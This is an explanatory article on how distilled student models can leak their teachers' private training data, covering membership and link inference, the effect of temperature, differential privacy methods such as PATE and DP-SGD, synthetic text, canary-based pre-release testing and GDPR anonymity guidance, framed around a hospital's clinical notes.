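Some models learn from links between records as well as the records. For example, a hospital might link patients who share a household or a doctor. In *Unveiling Graph Copycats*, Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues trained teachers on linked data such as citation networks and distilled them into simple students that received no links.

Even when the student trained on separate data, their attack reached 90% precision at a 1% false-positive rate on one citation network. If members and non-members were equally common in the test, the attack identified about 9% of the members. If only one record in 100 were a member, its precision would be about 8%.

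When teacher and student trained on the same data, the student also revealed links between records. A test that compared the student's answers for two records distinguished linked from unlinked pairs with an AUROC of up to 0.875. In a hospital, the student could reveal that two patients live together, even though it never received that information.

The membership results for students trained on the teacher's data need some caution. Agbaje and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 in one case, which fell to 0.13 when they removed a comparison model from the attack. They conclude that the comparison model is essential, but 0.13 is far from the chance level of 0.5, and reversing the attack's predictions would give 0.87. The attack's scores apparently still separated members from non-members, but in the wrong direction.

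### Comparing published teachers with their students

For *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) ran up to three membership tests on 12 published teacher-student pairs, including BERT and DistilBERT, and concluded that students protect their training data less well than teachers do. This conclusion seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality.

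Published students such as DistilBERT usually train on the original data themselves, so there is no real conflict. The evidence for the conclusion is also weak. Most differences in attack accuracy between teachers and students were not statistically significant, and of the ten that were, seven showed lower accuracy for the teacher.

The tests have bigger problems. For BERT and GPT-2, the non-members came from a dataset of instructions published in 2024, while BERT's members came from books. A test could separate these by style without detecting membership. Cui and colleagues also used a random threshold, within limits, for calling a record a member. Some accuracies were as low as 6% on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. An attack that is wrong 94% of the time would be right 94% of the time if its answers were reversed, so a low score here doesn't indicate good privacy. The same problem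 affects the defences they propose, which they rank by how far each one lowers attack accuracy.

Their main example compares Llama 3.1 8B with a smaller Llama student. The records that the attack classified correctly only on the student were all members, and those it classified correctly only on the teacher were all non-members. This would happen if the threshold simply made the attack answer "member" more often for the student. The attack's overall accuracy was 50% on the teacher and 52% on the student, so it detected almost nothing in either.

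### Why studies disagree about temperature

Some studies found that raising the temperature in soft distillation improves privacy, and others found that it does the opposite.

| Study | Student's training data | Leak measured | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Separate from the teacher's | Membership | Less leakage, but lower accuracy |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Separate from the teacher's | Membership | More leakage |
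| Behrens and Zdeborová | Part of the teacher's | Memorised facts | More leakage |
| Borkar and colleagues | Same as the teacher's | Extraction | Less leakage |
| Agbaje and colleagues | Separate from the teacher's | Membership | Depends on the type of teacher |

Jagielski and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 4. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified about four times as many members at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while the students' accuracy hardly changed. They suspect that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw less leakage because their higher temperatures, up to 10, made the students worse at their task, and a student that learns less from its teacher also learns less about the teacher's records.

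The parrot example helps explain why a higher temperature can leak more. Suppose a teacher trained on the parrot labels a photograph of a red truck as 98% truck, 1.5% bird and 0.5% car, while a teacher trained without it gives 98%, 1% and 1%. The probability of "bird" differs by half a percentage point. At a temperature of 4, the first label becomes roughly 62% truck, 22% bird and 17% car, the second becomes 61%, 19% and 19%, and the difference grows to more than two points. At a temperature of 0.25, both labels are almost exactly 100% truck, and the difference disappears. It would also disappear at an extremely high temperature, because every class would get the same probability.

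Borkar and colleagues measured leakage from a student trained on the private text itself. Flatter targets trained this student to assign less probability to the exact next word. They note that their result differs from that of Jagielski and colleagues, but both can be right, because a higher temperature can stop a student from reproducing text it was trained on while giving it more information about records that only the teacher was trained on.

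In the hospital's arrangement, the student receives no notes, so it can reproduce private text only if the teacher writes some. This is a reason to use a low temperature or, more simply, to save only the word "urgent" or "routine" and discard the probabilities. The student may then need more case reports to reach the same accuracy, but these are public, so it is easy to use more of them. A single note in the teacher's training data could still change the label of a borderline case report, which is a reason to drop the reports that the teacher labels with the least confidence. This advice applies only to students that sort notes. For a student that writes summaries, hard distillation means training on the teacher's text, which can contain a patient's record.

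## Adding a differential privacy guarantee

Saving only the labels and dropping uncertain case reports should reduce what the student learns about individual patients, but the hospital can't tell how much protection any one patient gets. Jagielski and colleagues point out that distillation alone gives no rigorous guarantee. Differential privacy provides a guarantee for every record, including unusual ones, by adding random noise at some step between the notes and the finished student. The noise usually makes the student less accurate.

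### What the guarantee limits

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of notes that differ in one note, and let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

If we ignore $\delta$, one note can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This factor is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and almost 3,000 when it is 8, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

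The set $S$ could contain all the models for which some attack answers "member". The definition therefore limits every membership test, including those that nobody has invented yet:

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can identify more than about 2.7% of members if $\varepsilon$ is 1, or 7.4% if it is 2. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a tighter limit, but it is still 99.97%.

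The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the $e^{\varepsilon}$ bound doesn't hold. A procedure that picked one of 10,000 notes at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/10{,}000$. So $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of records, although two of the experiments described below set it to exactly that value.

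The guarantee applies to one record at a time. If a patient has 14 notes in the training data, the limit on privacy loss for all of them together is $14\varepsilon$, unless the hospital treats each patient's notes as a single record. A doctor's phone number that appears in hundreds of notes gets practically no protection.

Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. If someone trains a student on a differentially private result, any given outcome of that training corresponds to a set of results that would have led to it, and the inequality already covers every set. The same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ therefore apply to the student, as long as nobody uses the private notes again. This guarantee puts a numerical limit on the student's leakage, whereas the earlier ceiling was only that the student can't leak more than its teacher.

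### Letting 250 teachers vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the best-known way to combine distillation with differential privacy. They called it PATE, for private aggregation of teacher ensembles. The hospital could use it as follows:

1. It splits its million notes into 250 groups of about 4,000, keeping each patient's notes together, and trains a separate teacher on each group.
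2. It gives the same published case report to all 250 teachers and counts the votes for each label.
3. It adds random noise to each count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. It trains the student on the case reports and the released labels, and keeps the teachers private.

Suppose the hospital adds a third label, "soon", and a case report gets 190 votes for "urgent", 40 for "soon" and 20 for "routine". If one patient's notes changed, only the teacher trained on them could answer differently, so at most one vote would move. The counts might become 189, 41 and 20, for example.

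The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, and the released label is

$$\arg\max_j\Big\{n_j+\text{Lap}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\Big\}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of votes for label $j$. Papernot and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, so the noise on each count has an average size of 20 votes. Shifting a count by one vote changes the probability of any noisy count by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma}$. A moved vote shifts two counts, which gives a factor of at most $e^{2\gamma}$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for each answer. (Their evaluation section gives 0.05 per answer, but their theorem supports 0.1.) Picking the winner is later processing, so it adds nothing to the cost.

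By simple addition, 100 answers cost an $\varepsilon$ of 10. But that total assumes that every answer reveals as much as it possibly could about the same patient, which is very unlikely when the noise is independent each time. If the hospital accepts a small $\delta$, the cost of $T$ answers is at most

$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2+2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For 100 answers and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, this is 5.80.

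Papernot and colleagues lowered the figure further by taking the votes into account. If $n^*$ is the number of votes for the leading label, the probability that noise makes another label win is at most

$$\sum_{j\neq *}\frac{2+\gamma(n^*-n_j)}{4\exp\big(\gamma(n^*-n_j)\big)}$$

With votes of 190, 40 and 20, the limit on the probability of a different winner is about 0.2%. The answer will almost certainly be "urgent" whether or not a particular patient's notes were in the archive, so it reveals very little about that patient. By their method, the total privacy loss for 100 answers with votes like these would be only about 1.5. Votes of 100, 90 and 60 would not reduce the calculated loss, because the limit is then about 51%. A total calculated this way depends on the private votes, so publishing it exactly could reveal something about them. Papernot and colleagues explain how to add noise to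 the total but report their own totals without noise.

Their results were strong for 2016. They trained 250 teachers on images of handwritten digits and used 100 of the teachers' answers to train the student, at an $\varepsilon$ of 2.04. The student classified 98.0% of test images correctly, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the data without privacy. The previous best private result was 97% at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. On photographs of house numbers, the student reached 90.7% with 1,000 answers and an $\varepsilon$ of 8.19, compared with 92.8% without privacy. With 500 answers, $\varepsilon$ fell to 5.04 but accuracy dropped to 82.7%. The students also learned from thousands of unlabelled images, which helps explain why 100 labels were enough for the digits.

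People can query the trained student without limit, or even download it, without weakening the guarantee. If the hospital instead used the 250 teachers to sort new notes, each answer would add to the privacy loss. Privacy loss also adds up across models. A hospital that trained a new student on the same patients' notes every year, with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 each time, could reach a total of 10 after five years.

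PATE needs a lot of data, since each teacher trains on only a small part of it. With 10,000 notes instead of a million, each of the 250 teachers would have just 40. PATE also works much better for a student that classifies notes than for one that writes summaries. Teachers would have to vote on every token of a summary, choosing from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and each token would add to the privacy loss.

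### Adding noise during training

The usual method for models that write text is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each record in a small batch, averages the gradients and adjusts the model accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total:

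$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C(g_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$, $B$ is the batch size, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping keeps any one note from shifting the summed gradient by more than $C$, and the noise hides shifts of that size. The software tracks the total $\varepsilon$ over all training steps. Large batches help accuracy because the same amount of noise is spread over more notes.

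The hospital can add this noise while training the teacher, the student or both, and the choice determines which patients the guarantee covers.

| Where the hospital adds noise | Notes the guarantee covers | Notes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers' votes (PATE) | The teachers' training notes | Real notes in the transfer set |
| Training the teacher | The teacher's training notes | Real notes in the transfer set |
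| Training the student | Notes in the student's training records, including any shown only to the teacher | The teacher's training notes |
| Training both | Both sets, though the costs add up for notes in both | None of these |

If a public model labels the hospital's 10,000 notes, the hospital should add the noise during the student's training. If the hospital trains its own teacher on the archive and uses it to label published case reports, it should add the noise during the teacher's training or to the votes. Adding noise only during the student's training would then protect the published case reports, which don't need protection.

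### Noise in on-policy distillation

*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies DP-SGD to on-policy distillation. The student's prompts come from private texts, and DP-SGD clips the student's updates and adds noise to them. The teacher needs no noise because it is frozen and was never trained on the private records.

That condition is essential. If the hospital first tuned its teacher on the same notes, changing one note would change the teacher's probabilities for every other record. Clipping limits each record's gradient separately, so it wouldn't limit the total effect of that one note across all the records.

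Khadem and colleagues trained an 82-million-parameter student on patent abstracts and on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

| Training method | Reviews | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training without a teacher | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| Noisy training of both teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
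| Noisy training of a teacher that writes synthetic text for the student (DistilDP) | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| Noisy on-policy distillation (DP-OPD) | 41.68 | 30.63 |

The new method has the best scores, but its lead on patents depends on the loss function. When Khadem and colleagues tried five versions of the loss on patents, only the usual KL loss beat DistilDP. The other four scored between 32.63 and 34.31, and reverse KL, which leaked least in the earlier tests without noise, had the worst score. Each setting tried on private records also uses up some privacy, which the $\varepsilon$ for one training run doesn't include.

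Model size affected perplexity more than the method did. A 774-million-parameter model trained with noise at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 had a perplexity of 26.84 on reviews and 21.91 on patents, better than any of the small students despite the stricter privacy limit. A hospital with enough computing power might do better to use such a model directly. All the models compared belong to the GPT-2 family from 2019, and Khadem and colleagues did not run membership tests.

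Lu and colleagues ran such tests, using the attack they had developed for students whose teachers receive privileged information. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student in three ways. The first adjusted all the student's parameters. The second used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The third combined LoRA with clipping and noise, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.

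| Subject | Training | Gain over the untrained student (points) | Attack AUROC | Members identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All parameters | 5.00 | 0.916 | 41.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA | 2.50 | 0.646 | 9.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA with noise | 1.67 | 0.490 | 1.4% |
| Medicine | All parameters | 3.98 | 0.966 | 74.0% |
| Medicine | LoRA | 2.46 | 0.787 | 26.8% |
| Medicine | LoRA with noise | 0.04 | 0.504 | 2.3% |
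| Programming | All parameters | 0.57 | 0.847 | 43.4% |
| Programming | LoRA | 0.14 | 0.659 | 14.6% |
| Programming | LoRA with noise | 0.07 | 0.510 | 2.7% |

LoRA alone reduced the leak considerably, but the attack still identified more than a quarter of the medical members. With noise added, the attack did little better than guessing, even when Lu and colleagues changed its settings.

An $\varepsilon$ of 8 doesn't guarantee this result, since it would formally permit an almost perfect attack. The protection was found experimentally for this particular attack, and a better attack might reveal more. The formal guarantee is especially loose for mathematics, where the student trained on only 512 problems and $\delta$ was 1/512.

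The medical result is also less encouraging than it looks, because the student's exam score rose by only 0.04 points. The student had apparently learned almost nothing useful from the distillation, so it had little to leak. In mathematics the student kept some of the gain, but the test had only 30 questions with eight attempts each. A gain of 5.00 points is 12 more correct answers out of 240, and a gain of 1.67 points is 4 more, so chance could account for much of the difference. Most of the loss in mathematics also came from switching to LoRA, before any noise was added.

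### Results on discharge summaries

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports the test closest to the hospital's own task. Dufour and Duncan used 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC to train models to assign the 50 most common diagnostic codes. Every method produced a student with one billion parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

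One distillation method uses two teachers, both larger than the student, and trains them on the real summaries with noise. Each teacher uses half of the allowed $\varepsilon$. The first writes synthetic summaries, and the second scores the possible codes for each. The student trains only on the synthetic summaries and the scores, so the differential privacy guarantee also covers the student.

| Method | F1 at $\varepsilon=2$ | F1 at $\varepsilon=4$ | F1 at $\varepsilon=6$ |
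|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training of the student | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Distillation from two noisy teachers | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Synthetic summaries without teacher scores | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

Without noise, the same student scored 0.521. Distillation did best at the two looser settings, but at an $\varepsilon$ of 2, using the whole privacy budget on the student worked better. Distillation seems to work because of the teachers' scores. At an $\varepsilon$ of 6, synthetic summaries alone gave an F1 of 0.222, even though their generator had the full privacy budget. Adding a teacher's scores raised the F1 to 0.330.

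Dufour and Duncan recommend distillation as the most practical approach, but it took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 5 to 10 hours for noisy training of the student. It also lost more than a third of the F1 score. The hospital's task is simpler, so its F1 score might drop less.

Their membership tests gave AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.512 for the private students, and 0.565 for the student trained with LoRA and no noise. They did not use reference models, so these tests were weaker than those of Lu and colleagues. The low AUROC for the LoRA student is therefore not good evidence that a hospital can safely leave out the noise.

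A teacher trained with noise can also start giving the most common labels to almost everything. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026) warns that distillation helps little when this happens. In that study, a teacher trains with noise on audio and privileged information, then labels a separate set of recordings for an audio-only student. If few of the hospital's notes are urgent, its teacher might label nearly every case report "routine" and still appear accurate, so staff should check how often it assigns the "urgent" label before they train the student.

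### Synthetic notes as a transfer set

A hospital could train an in-house model on its notes with DP-SGD, then use the model to generate synthetic notes as the transfer set. The differential privacy guarantee would cover any number of synthetic notes, because generating them requires no further access to the real ones. A hosted teacher could then label the synthetic notes without receiving any real ones, although making them useful is difficult.

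In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text carries over facts or only the style of the original. They created about 200,000 texts describing fictional creatures, with each tested fact appearing in about 200 of them. They also used recent news articles that their four-billion-parameter model had not previously trained on. They trained the model on the originals or on synthetic versions, then asked it questions.

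| Training text | Correct answers, fictional creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon=100$ | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon=10$ | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Differential privacy is meant to hide a fact that appears in only one record. These facts appeared in hundreds of records, yet most were lost even at an $\varepsilon$ of 100, which is far too high to be a meaningful guarantee. The synthetic texts preserved the style much better. The synthetic creature texts scored 0.83 for overall similarity to the original texts without differential privacy, and 0.73 at an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

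Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is partly responsible. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce large gradients, and clipping shortens those the most. Training the question-answering model directly on the originals with noise did only slightly better, which suggests that much of the information is lost before the model generates any text.

They also tested Private Evolution, which trains no model on the records. A pre-trained model writes candidate texts, a noisy count identifies the candidates closest to the private records, and the model writes variations of those. With this method, the model answered 0.2% of the creature questions correctly, a lower share than without training. This makes sense because selecting among candidates can't add facts the model never writes.

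Differentially private synthetic text preserves broad categories better than specific facts. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of generating it on nine medical, financial and legal datasets, with an $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 4. On a task that sorted MIMIC discharge summaries into broad diagnostic groups, classifiers trained on real summaries had F1 scores of 73% to 76%, and always choosing the most common answer gave 52.5%. Classifiers trained on text from a version of Private Evolution, at an $\varepsilon$ of 4, scored about 65% to 66%. The hospital's "urgent" and "routine" labels are more like these broad groups than 50 separate codes, so synthetic notes might work for its task. However, no method was best on every dataset, and on one legal task none did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer.

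Sun and colleagues also found that synthetic text tended to be better when the records treated as private were already on the public web, where the underlying model had probably trained on them. The hospital's notes shouldn't be on the web, so its results could be worse than published ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model learned before the hospital started training it. In a few tests on unusual records, an attack that used only the synthetic text did better than the stated $\varepsilon$ should allow. Earlier exposure to the records might explain this, but the excess was confined to narrow ranges and may be partly chance.

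Newer methods may narrow the gap. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, adds noise to it, and steers a language model's output towards the noisy embedding. On two datasets, the generated text was closer to the original and more useful for later tasks than text from Private Evolution or from a model trained with DP-SGD. But an embedding condenses a whole passage, so this approach may also lose specific facts.

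### Notes that the provider has already received

The differential privacy guarantee limits what the released student reveals, so it doesn't protect notes that the hospital has already sent to a hosted teacher, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ wouldn't change what the provider holds. It also doesn't cover notes that the student later sends on to the teacher. Hanke and colleagues point out that differential privacy isn't designed to protect the queries that people send to a model.

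The hospital also needs to protect its working files. PATE's 250 teachers train without noise and may have memorised parts of their notes, and a labelled transfer set of real notes is as confidential as the notes. If the hospital published either one along with the student, the student's $\varepsilon$ would no longer bound what an outsider could learn.

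## Testing a student model before release

A differential privacy guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 does not rule out an almost perfect attack, and many organisations train with no guarantee. In either case, the hospital would have to attack its own student model to find out what it reveals. The hospital has to do most of the preparation before training, because a fair test needs comparable notes that the student never received.

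### Who might attack, and what they know

The hospital should first write down who could access the student model and what each would know. A nurse who uses the sorting tool can submit a note and read the label. A researcher who downloads the student can compute any probability it assigns. A former employee may also know the training settings, which teacher model was used and which clinics the notes came from.

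The hospital could easily underestimate an attacker. Lu and colleagues found that synthetic data can support an effective attack, so outsiders may not need real discharge notes to train reference models. A sensible rule is to give the testers everything that the best-informed plausible attacker would have. If the hospital plans to publish the student's parameters, the testers should have them too.

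### Setting notes aside

Suppose the teacher has labelled 10,000 notes, each from a different patient. The hospital picks 2,000 at random as test notes and randomly assigns half to training. The student trains on those 1,000 and the 8,000 notes that weren't picked. The remaining 1,000 test notes are the non-members, and they come from the same clinics and years as the members.

The testers then train 16 reference models in the same way as the student, each on the same 8,000 notes and a different random half of the 2,000 test notes. Each test note is therefore missing from the training data of about eight reference models, the number Lu and colleagues used. This design requires no extra labels, whereas training the reference models on fresh notes could mean sending thousands more patients' records to a hosted teacher just to run a privacy test.

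With this design, the teacher has to label 1,000 notes that the student never uses, and the student has a tenth less training data. By the trend that Mansuri and colleagues found for scan reports, the smaller training set would lower the student's score by only about 0.005. If the hospital retrained the student on all 10,000 notes after it passed, the result would be a different, untested model.

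All of a patient's notes should go into the same group. Otherwise, a non-member note could contain whole paragraphs copied from a member note. The two groups would then be harder to tell apart in the test, and the student would look safer than it is.

### Planting test strings

The hospital can also add fictional notes, called canaries, to the training data and check whether the student shows traces of them. Canaries put no patient at risk, and the testers can choose how unusual they are and how often they appear.

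Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, used canaries to test a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on film reviews or news articles. They created 1,000 canaries for each test, put about half of them into the training data 12 times each, and left the rest out. They also trained four reference models, each with a different selection, so that two of the four had trained on any given canary. A canary's score is the probability $P$ that the tested model gives it, divided by the average from the reference models:

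$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{tested}}(\text{canary})}{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}P_k(\text{canary})}$$

For example, models trained with a canary might give it a probability of one in a million, and models trained without it one in a billion. The reference average is then about one in two million. The score is about 2 if the tested model was trained on the canary and about 0.002 if it was not.

This test had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.999 when the tester had access to the model's probabilities. Unusual canaries were the easiest to detect, because a model can predict them only by memorising them.

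Meeus and colleagues then considered an attacker who has only synthetic text written by the model. This matters to a hospital whose teacher trains on confidential notes and writes the student's training text. The attacker counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and estimates how likely each word $w_j$ is to follow the one before it:

$$P(w_j\mid w_{j-1})=\frac{C(w_{j-1},w_j)+1}{C(w_{j-1})+V}$$

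Here $C$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs, and $V$ is the number of different words. The attacker multiplies these probabilities along a canary to get its overall probability, then compares the result with the same calculation for the reference models' text.

This attack had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model itself. Searching the synthetic text for copied sentences would probably have found nothing. In one experiment, the synthetic text contained on average 29.6 of a canary's two-word sequences if the model had trained on it and 28.0 if it had not. Most of the canary's four-word sequences never appeared in either case.

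The most unusual canaries were almost useless for this second attack. The model had memorised them, but it rarely wrote anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. Canaries with an ordinary opening and an improbable ending usually worked better. On film reviews, AUROC was 0.76 for canaries that became strange after 30 words and 0.67 for those that were strange throughout. This advantage disappeared at a 1% false-positive rate, where canaries that were ordinary throughout worked best for reviews and canaries that were strange throughout worked best for news. Because the best design varied, the hospital should plant a mixture of them.

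The hospital should also plant fewer canaries. Five hundred canaries repeated 12 times would add 6,000 texts to the student's 9,000 notes and could make the student worse at its job. The hospital might instead write 200 fictional notes, put 50 into training once and another 50 sixteen times, and leave out the other 100. A note planted once resembles an ordinary patient's note, while one planted sixteen times is closer to the worst case, such as details copied through a long series of notes.

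The hospital should plant the canaries wherever the confidential material enters. If it trains its teacher on the notes, the canaries should go in the teacher's training data. If it gives the full notes only to the teacher, it could plant canaries in the full notes but not in the case descriptions. Any trace of them detected in the student would then have to come from the teacher's probabilities.

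### Running the attacks

One membership test isn't enough. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* reports results for seven tests on each teacher. On the GPT-2 teacher, the best test identified 62% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and the worst identified 0.2%. A test that used the original, untuned teacher as its reference model identified 3% of members in the GPT-2 teacher but 64% in the OPT teacher. A hospital that chose this test because it worked on the OPT teacher could have badly underestimated leakage from the GPT-2 teacher.

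The testers should try at least a simple loss test, a likelihood-ratio test with the 16 reference models, and, for a student trained by on-policy distillation, Lu and colleagues' test on fresh answers. They should pick the test that does best on half of the test notes and report its result on the other half, because its lead on the first half may be partly due to chance.

If the student generates text, the testers also need to run extraction tests. They can prompt the student with the opening of each training note and, separately, with the details on an appointment reminder. They should count near matches and reworded diagnoses as well as exact copies.

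A student that outputs only labels may still help someone guess a missing fact. The testers could submit two versions of a patient's note, one that mentions HIV and one that doesn't, and check whether the student gives the true version higher confidence more often than the reference models do.

### The most exposed notes

An average over 1,000 members can hide a serious leak. Suppose the best test identifies 20 of them (2%) at a 1% false-positive rate, barely better than the 10 that guessing would identify. But if 15 of the 20 come from an HIV clinic that contributed only 50 of the members, the test has identified 30% of that clinic's patients. Testers should report results by clinic and diagnosis, and staff should read the notes with the highest scores.

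Measuring the risk to one patient is much harder. The tested student either trained on the patient's note or didn't, so a single attack gives one right or wrong answer. Jagielski and colleagues ran their attack on more than 1,000 models to estimate how often it was right about each record, and the estimates still had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. This was practical because each of their image models trained in under 15 seconds. With 16 models, the standard deviation would be about 12 points, so a tester could pick out the worst cases but not rank the notes reliably.

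If the hospital removes the most exposed notes and trains again, it has to repeat the test, because the new student may memorise others.

### Three models for comparison

The student's leak rate alone doesn't show whether distillation reduced leakage. The hospital needs to compare the student with three other models, and each comparison supports a different claim.

| Comparison model | Claim it can support |
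|---|---|
| The teacher | Releasing the student exposes less than releasing the teacher would |
| A model of the student's size, tuned directly on the notes | Distillation reduced the leak |
| A model of the student's size that never received the notes | The student reveals little more than it would have without them |

Comparing only the student and the teacher, as people often do, can overstate how much distillation reduces leakage, because part of the difference may come from the student's smaller size. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, small models trained directly on the text also memorised less than the teacher. If the teacher is a hosted model that never trained on the notes, comparing its leakage with the student's doesn't measure how well distillation protects them.

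The third model, which never received the test patients' notes, matters most for the decision to release. Any medical language model can complete a standard list of symptoms or infer HIV from a list of drugs. If the student predicts the right diagnosis for 30% of patients and the third model does so for 28%, the notes account for only about 2 percentage points. The third model should be trained on other patients' notes from the same hospital so that it learns the hospital's style. The reference models can serve this purpose, since each was trained without half of the test notes.

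For a fair comparison, the small models should also start from the same parameters, go through the data the same number of times and do the task about equally well, because a model that has learned nothing from the data can't leak it. The directly tuned model needs its own reference models, or the attack on it will be weaker than the attack on the student.

### Reading a positive result

Lu and colleagues' test identified 74% of members at a 1% false-positive rate for the most exposed of their student models. If an attacker used an equally accurate test on 10,000 candidate notes, of which 100 were members, it would flag 74 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 74 of the 173 flags, or 43%, would be correct.

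If half of the 10,000 candidates are members, the same test flags 3,700 members and 50 non-members, so about 99% of its flags are correct. Because this percentage depends on the share of members in the test, a hospital that reports it should also report that share. The 43% is still worrying, because a flag raises the attacker's chance of being right about a given patient from 1% to 43%.

The false-positive rate is uncertain. Lu and colleagues tested 512 non-members, so a rate of 1% means the test wrongly flagged about five. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%. In the example with 100 members, the share of correct flags could therefore be between about 25% and 70%. The hospital's 1,000 non-members would narrow this range somewhat, but measuring a rate of 0.1% properly would take about 10,000 non-members.

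### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the testers pick 1,000 training notes at random, try to extract each one, and fail every time. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of 1,000 failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

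If the true extraction rate were 0.3%, the test would still find no extractable notes one time in 20. At that rate, someone could extract 27 patients' notes out of the 9,000 used to train the student.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand prompts about the same 50 patients provide much less evidence than one prompt about each of 1,000 patients. The hospital can avoid the sampling problem by testing all 9,000 notes, which is practical for a small student. If none leaks, the hospital will know that the notes are safe from that prompt and that way of generating text, but a different prompt might still extract them.

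### Mistakes that distort a test

The most common mistake is to take members and non-members from different sources or periods, as Cui and colleagues did. If the hospital's members were from 2024 and its non-members from 2026, a test could separate them by a new drug name or a redesigned form. The mistake can also hide a leak, because if the newer notes contain more standard phrases, the student will predict them easily and they will look like members.

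Random assignment prevents most of this, but the testers should check. They can train a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using only the text, without the student. Its accuracy on notes left out of its own training should be close to 50%. Cui and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence:

$$\pm\,1.96\times\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{members}}}+\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{n_{\text{non-members}}}}$$

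The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of non-members that the classifier correctly identifies. With 1,000 notes in each group, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. An accuracy of 51% is therefore consistent with guessing, but 56% would mean the groups differ.

The opposite mistake is to treat a weak test's failure to find leakage as proof of safety. The simple loss test performed close to chance on Lu and colleagues' student models, even though their own test identified many members. The canaries help expose weak tests because the testers know which notes were planted. If a test can't find fictional notes that the hospital planted sixteen times, it is probably too weak to provide much evidence about real patients.

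Even a good test sets only a lower limit on the risk, as Meeus and colleagues point out, because someone may later find a better attack. A formal guarantee sets an upper limit. If the hospital has both, a wide gap between them means the actual risk is still uncertain.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

For a hospital in the EU, the results also have legal consequences, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The main guidance on when a model counts as anonymous is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for ensuring that national regulators apply the GDPR consistently.

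The Board says a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous just because it consists of numbers. Regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the cost, the time and any other information an attacker would need.

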